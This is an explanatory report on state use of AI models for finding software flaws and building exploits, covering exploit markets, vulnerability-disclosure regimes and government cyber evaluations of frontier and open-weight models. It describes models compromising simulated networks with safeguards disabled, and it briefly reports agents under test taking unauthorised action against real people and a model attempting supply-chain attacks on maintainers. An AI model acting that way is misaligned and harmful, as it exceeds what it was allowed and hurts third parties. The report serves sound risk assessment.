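# State use of AI models to find software flaws and attack with them: the threat and the public evidence

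## What the threat is and how states obtained exploits before AI

For decades, intelligence services have broken into computers to read the private information of other governments, companies and individuals. Many of these break-ins depend on software flaws. Finding a flaw and working out how to use it to break in used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. AI models can now do some of this work, so a state service might delegate much of it to a model.

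Suppose an intelligence service wants to read a foreign shipping company's files. The steps are the same whether the service is American, British, Chinese, Russian, North Korean or Iranian. The company exchanges documents with its customers through a file-sharing application that thousands of other firms also use. The service gets a copy of the application and has an AI model examine it. After some hours, the model finds a flaw in how the application checks who is asking for a file. It writes a short program to exploit the flaw, tests it on the service's copy and corrects it until it works. The service then uses the program to break into the shipping company's system, where the model finds the contracts and copies them before anyone at the company notices.

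The mistake in this story is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is an error in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. The short program is an exploit, meaning code or input that uses a flaw to gain access or control. A flaw unknown to the application's maker is a zero-day, named for the number of days the maker has had to fix it. No fix exists when an attacker first uses it. A known flaw is already public, often with a fix that many users have not installed. The AI in the story is an agent, meaning that it uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. Agents usually run inside an agent framework, which is software that gives one or more agents their tools, memory and tasks.

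### The capability chain

The shipping company loses its contracts only if six steps succeed in order. These steps make up the capability chain, and each has its own test of success.

1. Access to a capable model. The service can run the model on whatever it wants examined, as often as it needs, without the developer refusing or closing the account. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually sits behind the developer's safeguards: training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit misuse. With an open-weight model the monitoring and the account checks fall away, since anyone can download its parameters and run it unsupervised.
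2. Access to the target's software. The service holds a copy close enough to what the target runs that a flaw in one is a flaw in the other. This is easy for software that anyone can buy or download, and much harder for an application that an organisation wrote for itself and keeps on its own servers.
3. Finding a flaw. The model points to a real mistake in a part of the program that an attacker could reach. A convincing description of a mistake that does not exist is a failure.
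4. Confirming the flaw and building an exploit. The exploit gives access or control on a test copy, and does so again on the next try.
5. Using the exploit on the real target. The service gets into the organisation it chose, on a system whose version, settings and defences may differ from those of the test copy.
6. Acting inside unnoticed. The service obtains what it came for before the defenders detect it and throw it out.

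Success at one step of an attack is weak evidence of success at the next. A model that finds a real flaw may be unable to build an exploit for it, and an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail against a monitored network. An intelligence service with its own copy of the software can let a model attack it a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works, but a single failed attempt on the real target may alert the defenders. Some operations skip steps. A service can use a known flaw instead of searching for a new one, or trick an employee into giving up a password, which requires no software flaw.

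### How states obtained exploits before AI

Uplift is the usual term for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. It depends on what the attacker could already do. A given model may provide less uplift to a service that already has trained researchers and a budget for buying exploits than to a service that has neither.

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compares the American and Chinese supply of exploits, drawing on interviews with about thirty officials, company founders and researchers, many of them anonymous. Interviewees estimated that developing one zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time engineering, up from days or weeks in the early 2000s. Three of them estimated that thousands of people worldwide could find zero-days and write exploits for them, but that only a few hundred could learn to do it well.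 These figures are practitioners' guesses, and the secrecy of the trade makes them hard to check.

Attackers spend much of their time on the work that follows finding a flaw. They have to establish whether the flaw is usable, whether the exploit works every time or might crash the program and give them away, and whether it works on more than one version. On a modern phone or company system, they often have to join several exploits together, each getting past a different layer of defence. Meanwhile, the maker may find and fix the flaw, and months of work would then lose most of their value.

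Some states do this work in-house. DeSombre Bernsen describes the American government's own capabilities as highly sophisticated, and thinks it likely that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share tools as well as intelligence. But services in the United States and China increasingly rely on private suppliers. In the United States, large defence contractors such as RTX and L3Harris hold many of the contracts and subcontract work to small specialist firms. Some agencies buy single exploits, while others pay a flat annual fee for access to everything a firm finds. Less skilled government customers buy a complete spying service, such as the Pegasus spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. According to DeSombre Bernsen, Google looked at the zero-days it caught attackers using in 2023 and 2024 and attributed around half of them to commercial vendors with government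 customers.

Leaked files from iSoon, a hacking contractor in Chengdu, showed that it sold Chinese government clients targeting platforms, break-ins on request, and data it had already stolen. According to DeSombre Bernsen, large technology companies such as Qihoo360 and Huawei also serve the Chinese military directly and pay smaller firms for part of the work. North Korea has repeatedly hacked vulnerability researchers to steal their exploits.

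Between the person who finds a flaw and the government that uses it there may be several brokers. A former official of the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market might sell a good flaw for 100,000 dollars, and that the final customer might pay 750,000 to a million. The buyer often cannot tell who found the flaw, and the finder cannot tell how many governments now have it. Since the deals are private, outsiders know little about these middlemen, as researchers acknowledge in the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a study of the trade. (The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, also published DeSombre Bernsen's work and much of the other public research on the subject, so the available picture leans heavily on one institution.)

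However, deceptive emails and known flaws account for more break-ins than zero-days do, because they are cheap and many organisations update their software late. DeSombre Bernsen likens a zero-day exploit to an F-35 fighter jet and an exploit for a known flaw to a commercial drone. The jet can do things the drone cannot, but both can deliver a payload. A service that wants the shipping company's contracts will probably try the cheaper methods first. AI therefore has two baselines to improve on, a scarce and expensive supply of zero-days and a cheap, plentiful supply of everything else, and a gain in one may mean little for the other.

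### China's reporting rule

Since 1 September 2021, the Chinese state has also had a legal right to be told about flaws that other people find. Under rules that three government bodies issued that July, software and hardware providers must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a law firm's summary, lists the related duties. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, except by arrangement with the maker and the authorities, and may not pass an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad other than the maker. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about 77,000 dollars at the time.

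The two-day deadline matters because an intelligence service can then learn of a flaw while the software's maker is still working on the fix. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with the national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. The organisations with access to that database include a known military contractor and the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A flaw reported this way is not strictly a zero-day, since the maker knows about it, but it is worth nearly as much to an attacker until the fix arrives.

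The evidence that Chinese state hackers could obtain flaws through the rule is stronger than the evidence that they have used them. Cary and Del Rosso cite Microsoft, which saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and named the rule as a likely reason, but they caution that less than a year of data does not make a trend. It is also uncertain how far the duty to report extends. Duan and Xie list the two-day deadline among the duties of product providers and say the rule encourages other people to report. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty more broadly, as covering flaws in products that a company merely uses. In the best-known test case, Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software that it had not made. The ministry then suspended Alibaba from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly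 reported the flaw to it. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the legal basis for the suspension remained unclear.

The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws independently of the 2021 rule, through its own database, whose partner companies must supply them. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 such companies with at least 1,190 researchers, who hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They judge that the ministry almost certainly evaluates these flaws for offensive use. Recorded Future, a security company, concluded in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) that China probably holds one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Those flaws would still need considerable work to become exploits, since much of the six to eighteen months comes after discovery.

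China was also trying to automate this work before today's models existed. In 2017 it launched a series of competitions for technology that could find, exploit and fix flaws without human help. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme with a related aim, called INGOTS, to automate creating and analysing linked exploits. DeSombre Bernsen discloses that its manager is her husband and one of her interviewees. Both governments wanted machines to do this work, but neither programme is evidence that a machine has done it in a real operation.

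### The American review of flaws

In the United States, companies and researchers report flaws to software makers voluntarily, and no law requires those reports to go through the government. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that government agencies already know about. Officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker about each flaw so it can be fixed, or keep it for intelligence, military or police use. CIO Dive summarised the interests they weigh in four groups: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. The White House published the unclassified part of the process's charter in November 2017, after criticism over a Microsoft Windows flaw that the National Security Agency had known about. Under the charter, the deciding board includes agencies whose job is protection, along with the State and Commerce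 departments.

Exploits that the government buys also go through the process, according to DeSombre Bernsen, unless an agency gets a waiver by showing a pressing national security need. An agency that buys an exploit therefore risks paying for it and then having the board disclose the flaw.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, runs a similar procedure without specific legislation. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) reports that the agency's former director Robert Hannigan said Britain releases more than 90 per cent of flaws, but insisted that it must keep "some tools". Outsiders cannot check the figure. It also counts all flaws equally, though the few that an agency keeps are presumably the most useful.

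China's rule requires flaws to be reported to the state, while the American process governs which known flaws the US government discloses. AI could disrupt both. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the American process needs to change because of the coming mass of AI-discovered flaws, and Ofonagoro (2026) describes in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* how governments could be left with fewer usable exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) found in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI is already measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws.

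### Three claims that people confuse

A headline about a state "hacking with AI" can refer to three different things. The most modest is that a state's operators use AI to translate, research a target, write more persuasive emails or program faster, while still making the decisions and breaking in themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that most documented misuse of language models was of this sort until 2025. A record of what the operators asked the model is almost enough to show this kind of use.

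A different claim is that AI finds the flaw, and perhaps builds the exploit too. The evidence for this has to show that the model found the flaw itself, without being given the answer or pointed to a flaw that was already public. People may then carry out the whole operation by hand.

The third claim is that AI runs the operation, choosing and taking most of the steps against a live target. This doesn't require a new flaw, because an agent can run a long campaign with known flaws, stolen passwords and tools that anyone can download. Autonomy is a matter of degree, so it matters which steps the agent took, how often a person stepped in and who checked the results. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a change from assistant to operator, and date it to the campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

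### Attribution

Investigators who name the party behind an attack commonly grade their confidence as low, moderate or high. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or would fit several culprits. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is credible and points to one culprit, but has gaps. High confidence means that several independent kinds of evidence agree, such as the servers, the tools, the choice of victims and intelligence from other sources. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong, and readers often have to take the grade on trust because companies and governments seldom publish all the evidence behind it.

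The terms state-sponsored and state-linked describe a government's role in an operation, which is separate from how confident the investigator is. An operation is state-sponsored if a source attributes it to a government or to a group working for one. It is state-linked if the signs point to a country or its interests but nobody has shown that its government directed it. For example, a hacker who writes in Russian and attacks Ukrainian ministries is state-linked until someone shows that the Russian government ordered the attack, paid for it or employed the hacker. Contractors are harder to classify because a company like iSoon may steal data before any government asks for it and sell it afterwards.

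An exploit alone is weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Brokers may sell the same one to several governments, and DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees report that researchers increasingly find the same flaw independently, which raises the risk of blaming the wrong party. The Atlantic Council's researchers could attribute only 72 of the 129 zero-days that attackers had used since 2014, according to The Record's *More zero-days have been linked to private companies than any nation-state*. They traced 14 of those 72 to the private companies that made the exploits, which does not show who the customers were.

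Western operations come to light in the same way, but less often. DeSombre Bernsen recounts that in 2020 and 2021 Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-days, exposed flaws in Android and Chrome, which ended several Western-led counterterrorism operations that relied on them. Much public attribution comes from American and allied companies and governments, which have less reason to name their own side, so the scarcity of reports about Western services is weak evidence about what those services do.

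## Controlled tests of AI on exploits and simulated networks

Researchers can learn much about what a model could do for an intelligence service by giving it a flawed program or a mock company network, telling it to attack, and recording how far it gets. No state takes part in these tests, so they cannot show that any state uses AI this way. But the testers know what the model started with, how many attempts it made and how often it failed, which investigators of a real intrusion seldom know.

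Most tests follow one of two designs. Some give the model a single program that contains a flaw and test whether it can produce a working exploit, and sometimes whether it can find the flaw as well. Others put the model in a cyber range, a simulated company network of several machines, and count how many steps of an attack it completes. Ranges mostly cover what an attacker does after getting into the network, usually with no defenders watching.

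Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, publish many of the results. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Any intelligence service with enough computers would soon be able to run Kimi K3 privately, so its abilities are a rough minimum for what such a service could have.

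### Building an exploit for a given flaw

The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to test how well Kimi K3 builds exploits. The benchmark consists of 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. The model is given each flaw and has to use it to gain increasing control over the program. The benchmark grades 16 capabilities, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At the lowest levels, the model reaches the faulty code and makes the program crash. At higher levels, it reads and changes the program's memory at will, and then takes over the order in which the program carries out its instructions. At the highest level, it can make the program run any code it likes, which specialists call arbitrary code execution.

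*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting 41 browser-engine flaws, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. Scores include credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the highest level, on any of the flaws. The most capable closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41, on average. Their overall score averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

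The value of partial progress toward an exploit depends on who is using the model. A reliable crash proves that the flaw is real and that an attacker can reach it, and a skilled researcher can build on that. This would save some time for a service that employs such researchers, but a service without them would only be able to crash the browser.

The comparison also favoured the closed American models, because the testers switched off their safeguards to measure the most they could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. The gap in the scores is therefore a gap in ability, and an ordinary customer of a closed model would get less than its score suggests, because the versions on public sale keep their safeguards on. UK AISI and CAISI add that their estimate of Kimi K3's general hacking ability is unusually uncertain, because it rests on this one benchmark.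 All 41 flaws are also in the same browser engine. Skill at corrupting a browser's memory is only indirect evidence of skill at finding mistakes like the one that lost the invented shipping company its files, which was in how an application checked who was asking for them.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the July figures for the closed models with a perfect score on ExploitBench, SecurityWeek reported. That score implies arbitrary code execution on every flaw. The benchmark is therefore no longer useful for comparing the strongest models.

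A model may get a perfect score on a public test partly because it saw the answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers fix V8's flaws in public, and researchers often publish explanations of how a flaw works, sometimes with a finished exploit. There is some evidence that memory cannot explain everything Astra does. SecurityWeek reported that, in a separate evaluation on more recently disclosed flaws, the model found two zero-days that nobody had pointed it to. It also broke out of a browser's sandbox, which is supposed to keep a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. ExploitBench does not test most of this combining of flaws.

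Contamination matters less to a state than to a scientist, because an exploit still works if the model reproduced it from training data about the flaw, and known flaws account for more break-ins than zero-days do. Contamination weakens ExploitBench as evidence about zero-days, but the result is still good evidence that a model can turn a published flaw into a usable tool.

### Finding the flaw as well

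In other tests, such as AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the model must itself find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve hidden text. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technical job with little knowledge of security to more than ten years in the field for the expert tasks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert tasks. A year earlier no model could complete any of them.

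These tasks still give the model a large hint, because somebody has planted a weakness for it to find. A researcher examining a real application cannot be sure there is one, and may spend weeks on a part of the program that contains nothing usable. Starting from the assumption that a flaw exists may also make a model more likely to report one that does not, which wastes the time of whoever checks it.

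Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, runs its FrontierCyber tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prepared route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the challenges that Irregular calls Easy, from 15 to 30 per cent on Medium, and from 17 to 39 per cent on Hard. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for a model, or the groups may be too small for the difference to mean much.

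FrontierCyber's tasks are closer than ExploitBench's to what an intelligence service would want done. The model can pass some of the challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic system, so the percentages are not a count of zero-days. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the same results by the security company Socket, lists browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases among the systems that the models attacked successfully. It also notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A service that wants to read a head of state's fully updated phone may well face an Elite problem, but most espionage targets are less well protected.

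Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. That record outside the laboratory is stronger evidence on this point than any benchmark.

### A simulated network with no defenders

Ranges, or simulated networks, test what an attacker can do after the point where most exploit tests end. AISI's The Last Ones, the range with the longest public record, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps, along a route the designers planted, to take over the network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the test doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

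On 30 March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, described how AI models performed in such tests. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, over eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model had completed the whole attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy and fairly easy to detect.

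The finding that no model could finish was out of date within weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight days after the NCSC's post. The model later finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarises AISI's results. By July, four publicly released closed models had also finished it. The table combines the results that AISI and CAISI have published.

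| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 11 | none reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 16 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best American models in July 2026 | closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The averages combine finished runs with runs that stopped much earlier. If Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once, its other nine runs must have stopped around step 15 on average, less than halfway. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs stopped around step 18 on average. An attacker who stops at step 18 of 32 may have collected some passwords and taken over several machines, but does not control the network. That might be enough for espionage if the files the attacker wants are on one of those machines.

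Small gains in reliability have a large effect over a long attack. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at each step 93 per cent of the time will finish about one run in ten, since 0.93 to the power of 32 is about 0.1. At 98.7 per cent per step, it will finish about two runs in three. This calculation is crude, because models on real ranges tend to get stuck at particular steps and can try again. Even so, it helps explain how, in a few months, models went from never finishing to usually finishing without becoming vastly better hackers.

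In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI points out that when a run stalls, its record does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. An intelligence service could deal with the second problem by having an operator watch the run and put the model back on course. The tests count any run that needs such help as a failure, so they probably underestimate what a competent operator and a model could do together.

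### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, called Zero Energy. It represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, more importantly, no planted route through it. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way through such a network without help.

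OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and a fault unrelated to the model cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars.

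Twelve successes out of twelve is a small sample, but that result would be very unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 74 per cent. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Some coverage contrasted the five months that AISI spent building the range with the five hours the model needed to beat it. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares building a test with passing it. AISI has not published a time for human experts attacking Zero Energy, so it is hard to judge how much faster the model was than a good team.

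How the models got in may matter more than how fast they did it. According to AISI, they went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had never seen that behaviour in its ranges. One objection to the earlier results is that a model could finish The Last Ones by recognising a sequence of textbook weaknesses laid out for it. The Zero Energy result bears on that objection because that range had no such sequence.

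AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk scale. One criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told all organisations that frontier models change their calculation of risk. In March, the NCSC had reported that no public model could finish.

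There are several reasons to be careful with the result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get round them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers also set up the range incorrectly, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud services and no employees using it. Thesis9 observes that a small network gives an attacker less ground to cover but also fewer ways in. An attacker in a real company could also deceive the staff.

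AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the model's ability, because a model that passes a test every time may be capable of harder ones. But the same model might achieve less against a company with people watching the network.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How far open models lag behind closed ones matters a great deal to any state that cannot count on an American company's cooperation. In July AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The upper figure came from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.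 It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Open models were also cheaper. A run of The Last Ones that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model was also much weaker on this range, so its low cost per run overstates its advantage.

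By December, an open model could complete some attacks on simulated networks with real protection. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newer model, whose weights became public in November, with a closed model that Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither finished the range called Zero Energy. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten runs on another, Doing Life, and Mythos 5 finished two. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better, since three successes in ten fits a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

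Doing Life simulates a more realistic company than The Last Ones does. Its network follows baseline security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). The testers disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to customers, and it refused nothing. A successful run cost about 42 dollars. In July, Kimi K3 had finished an undefended network with a planted route in one of ten attempts. Five months later, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got through a network with protections that many small companies lack.

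Mythos 5 came out four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro and five months before Kimi's weights were available to download, so the result fits AISI's earlier estimate. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will be able to beat Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that its July estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps.

### Attempts, defenders and the chosen target

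The cost of a run is trivial for a state, so money would not stop an intelligence service from trying repeatedly. DeSombre Bernsen's source suggested that a government might pay 750,000 dollars or more for one good flaw, and the same sum would buy more than four thousand median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The two purchases are not equivalent, because an exploit for a widely used product may give access to thousands of networks.

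Whether repeated attempts help depends on where they take place. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and about a 90 per cent chance in 22. When the service is working on its own copy of an application, that is nearly as good as a model that always works. A low score on an exploit benchmark should therefore offer little reassurance, unless the score is zero and stays at zero however many attempts the model gets.

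Runs against a live network are not independent, because one failure may alert the defenders. How useful a given success rate is also depends on the attacker. At a rate of one in ten, a criminal group that sends an agent after a hundred similar companies can be satisfied with ten break-ins at any of them. An intelligence service that wants the contracts of one shipping company has a nine in ten chance of getting nothing, and the failed attempt may warn the target. Services that collect from whole industries fall somewhere in between.

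The largest gap in the published tests is the lack of defenders. The Last Ones has none, so models have no reason to avoid detection. Zero Energy has automated controls but no team that watches for intruders and responds to them. AISI's results therefore cannot show whether the models could have stayed hidden or kept their access. The nearest thing to public evidence on this is the NCSC's observation in March that models were noisy, but it concerns much weaker models. A newer model might be quieter, particularly if its operators told it that stealth mattered.

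Some researchers have begun putting defenders into the ranges. Alias Robotics, a security company, worked with the University of Naples Federico II and a firm that runs simulations for military training to build ranges in which AI agents defend the network while other agents attack it. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when the defending agents closed off routes and changed the rules during the attack, the attackers succeeded in between 0 and 55 per cent of cases, depending on the set-up. The company has an interest in the finding, since it promotes automated defence, and the results vary so much that an average would mean little. They do suggest that a success rate from an undefended range can fall a long way once something responds, though in some set-ups the attackers still won about half the time. Few organisations have an automated defender that works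 at that speed, and an undefended range may be a fair model of a company where nobody checks the alerts over the weekend.

AISI runs some evaluations with access to the open internet. Its *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026 agents under test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Breaking into a chosen organisation from outside is still the step that the network tests cover least. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has got in, and the mistake in setting up Zero Energy made this step less distinct. According to Thesis9, AISI will test two separate starting points in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

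## Flaws that AI has found in software in use

Developers and security researchers also use AI models to examine the programs that companies and governments run. Their results are evidence about the middle steps of the capability chain, from finding a flaw to building an exploit. An intelligence service running the same model on the same program could expect similar results, though it would presumably keep the flaws secret.

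### What Mythos Preview found

The largest body of public results comes from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale, saying that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a comparable model.

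Anthropic's researchers had already spent several weeks looking for zero-days themselves. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asking it to look for a flaw and leaving it to work. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers have tested heavily. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit for it within several hours and without further human help. The exploit gives an outsider complete control of certain servers.

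These three flaws would differ greatly in value to a spy. The one in OpenBSD only lets an attacker crash a machine, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn the one in FFmpeg into a working exploit. Only the FreeBSD flaw would let an intelligence service read someone's files. Headline counts of AI-discovered flaws usually combine all three kinds.

The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than 20,000 dollars in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than 50 dollars, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about 10,000 dollars.

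The published figures on exploits come from separate experiments, so they don't show what share of all the flaws an attacker could use. In the most informative experiment, the researchers ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts outside data) in about a thousand open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully updated programs. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but it counts the failed runs, which a list of impressive examples leaves out. A state could also run the model many times on each entry point.

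The model wrote nearly a dozen exploits for Linux that combine two, three or four flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. It also found flaws that an attacker could reach from outside, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. The model would therefore have helped an attacker who already had access to a machine more than one who was still trying to break in.

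It did better with known flaws. The researchers gave it 100 publicly known Linux flaws. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Expert testers told Anthropic that they would have needed weeks to write some of the exploits the model wrote in hours. Company engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

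Two further results concern software like the shipping company's file-sharing application. Carlini and colleagues report that the model can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and that they used this ability to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. In March, the NCSC had named this kind of work as a weakness of the public models. The model also found mistakes in how applications check who is making a request, including several that let a stranger become an administrator. Automated tools have always struggled to find such mistakes because the program doesn't crash or do anything else obviously wrong.

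### How many of the flaws are real

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Mozilla's figure of 271 is better supported because the company fixed that many flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

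Anthropic's separate search of open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. These were the totals on 2 November for flaws of every severity.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
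| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers fixed | 629 |

Outside firms that Anthropic hires had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. They confirmed 94 per cent of those, but they define a real flaw generously, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix because an attacker could hardly ever reach them. The firms had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic reported.

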